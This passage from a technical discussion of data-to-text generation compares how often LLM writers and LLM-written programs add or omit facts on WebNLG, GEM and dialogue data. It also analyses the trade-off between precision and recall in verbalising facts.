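Automatic checks on larger sets give a more mixed picture. Each cell shows the percentage of texts with additions, then the percentage with omissions.

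| Writer | WebNLG | GEM factual data | GEM counterfactual data | Dialogue data |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prompted Llama 3.3 | 4.4 / 8.0 | 2.7 / 7.6 | 20.9 / 8.0 | 3.0 / 6.3 |
| Program by GPT-4.1 | 2.9 / 11.1 | 3.4 / 10.8 | 6.9 / 12.8 | 1.3 / 2.2 |
| Program by Qwen 3 235B | 2.6 / 4.0 | 2.6 / 4.0 | 7.1 / 10.6 | 1.8 / 10.6 |

On WebNLG, Qwen's program made fewer additions and omissions than Llama, while GPT-4.1's program made fewer additions but more omissions. On the dialogue data, GPT-4.1's program reduced both. If avoiding additions necessarily caused omissions, the programs would consistently omit more. The omissions look more like ordinary bugs. Lango and Dušek gave two software engineers the outputs in which people had found omissions, and the engineers fixed the code every time, almost always within five minutes.

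The counterfactual column also tests the effect of memory. When the facts were false, Llama's additions rose by 18 percentage points, compared with 3.5 for GPT-4.1's program, which has no memory of the real facts. A judge biased against false statements would have penalised both, so much of Llama's increase probably came from Llama itself. Newer models showed almost no such effect on the Czech and Slovak facts, so they may not show an effect this large.

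All these percentages come from using Llama 3.3 as the judge. This favored the programs, because they had been selected during development for passing tests that the same model graded. The programs also work only with the relations they were built for, and some failed on the GEM data because of differences in date formats.

### When fewer additions mean more omissions

A trade-off appears when a model is unsure which statements belong in the text. Suppose it includes a statement only if its confidence in the statement is at least $c$. Then

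$$\text{omission rate} = P(\text{confidence} < c \mid \text{supported}),$$

$$\text{addition rate} = P(\text{confidence} \ge c \mid \text{unsupported}).$$

Raising $c$ makes the model leave out more statements, so additions fall but omissions rise. Both rates can fall together only if the model gets better at distinguishing supported statements from unsupported ones.

Verbalisation should make this easy because the prompt lists all the supported facts, but the way the text is supposed to read makes it harder. For the four triples about Ana Ruiz and Norvik Lab, a very cautious model could write only "Ana Ruiz works at Norvik Lab", which has perfect precision but a recall of 1/4. The earlier flowing sentence, in which Ruiz wins the prize for her work at the lab and collaborates with Tomas Berg, has a recall of 3/4 but a precision of 3/5.

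Four short sentences would score 1 on both: "Ana Ruiz works at Norvik Lab. She won the Hale Prize. Tomas Berg also works at the lab. It dates from 1998." The paragraph would be choppy, though. Readers may accept that in text about a drug or a criminal record, where a false link could do real harm, but perhaps not in a travel guide.

Revising a text to add a missing fact can introduce a new error. If a checker flags that "Ana Ruiz works at Norvik Lab" omits the Hale Prize, the model may write "Ana Ruiz works at Norvik Lab, where she won the Hale Prize." This restores the prize but falsely links it to the lab. A system that rechecked only for missing facts would record the revision as an improvement. Asking for the missing fact in its own sentence would be safer.

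Of the remedies tested, trimming comes closest to a real trade-off between additions and omissions, though it removed far more additions than it introduced omissions. DCU-ADAPT-modPB also appeared to make such a trade-off, but a planning fault may partly explain that result. The rule-writing method has the best evidence that it reduces additions without increasing omissions, and fixed templates can also guarantee that every fact appears. Preference training with MuCAL and the longer prompt may each reduce both errors, but neither study counted them separately. Checking that the evidence is about the right entity targets misattribution and would not prevent a missing fact or a false link between two facts about the same person.
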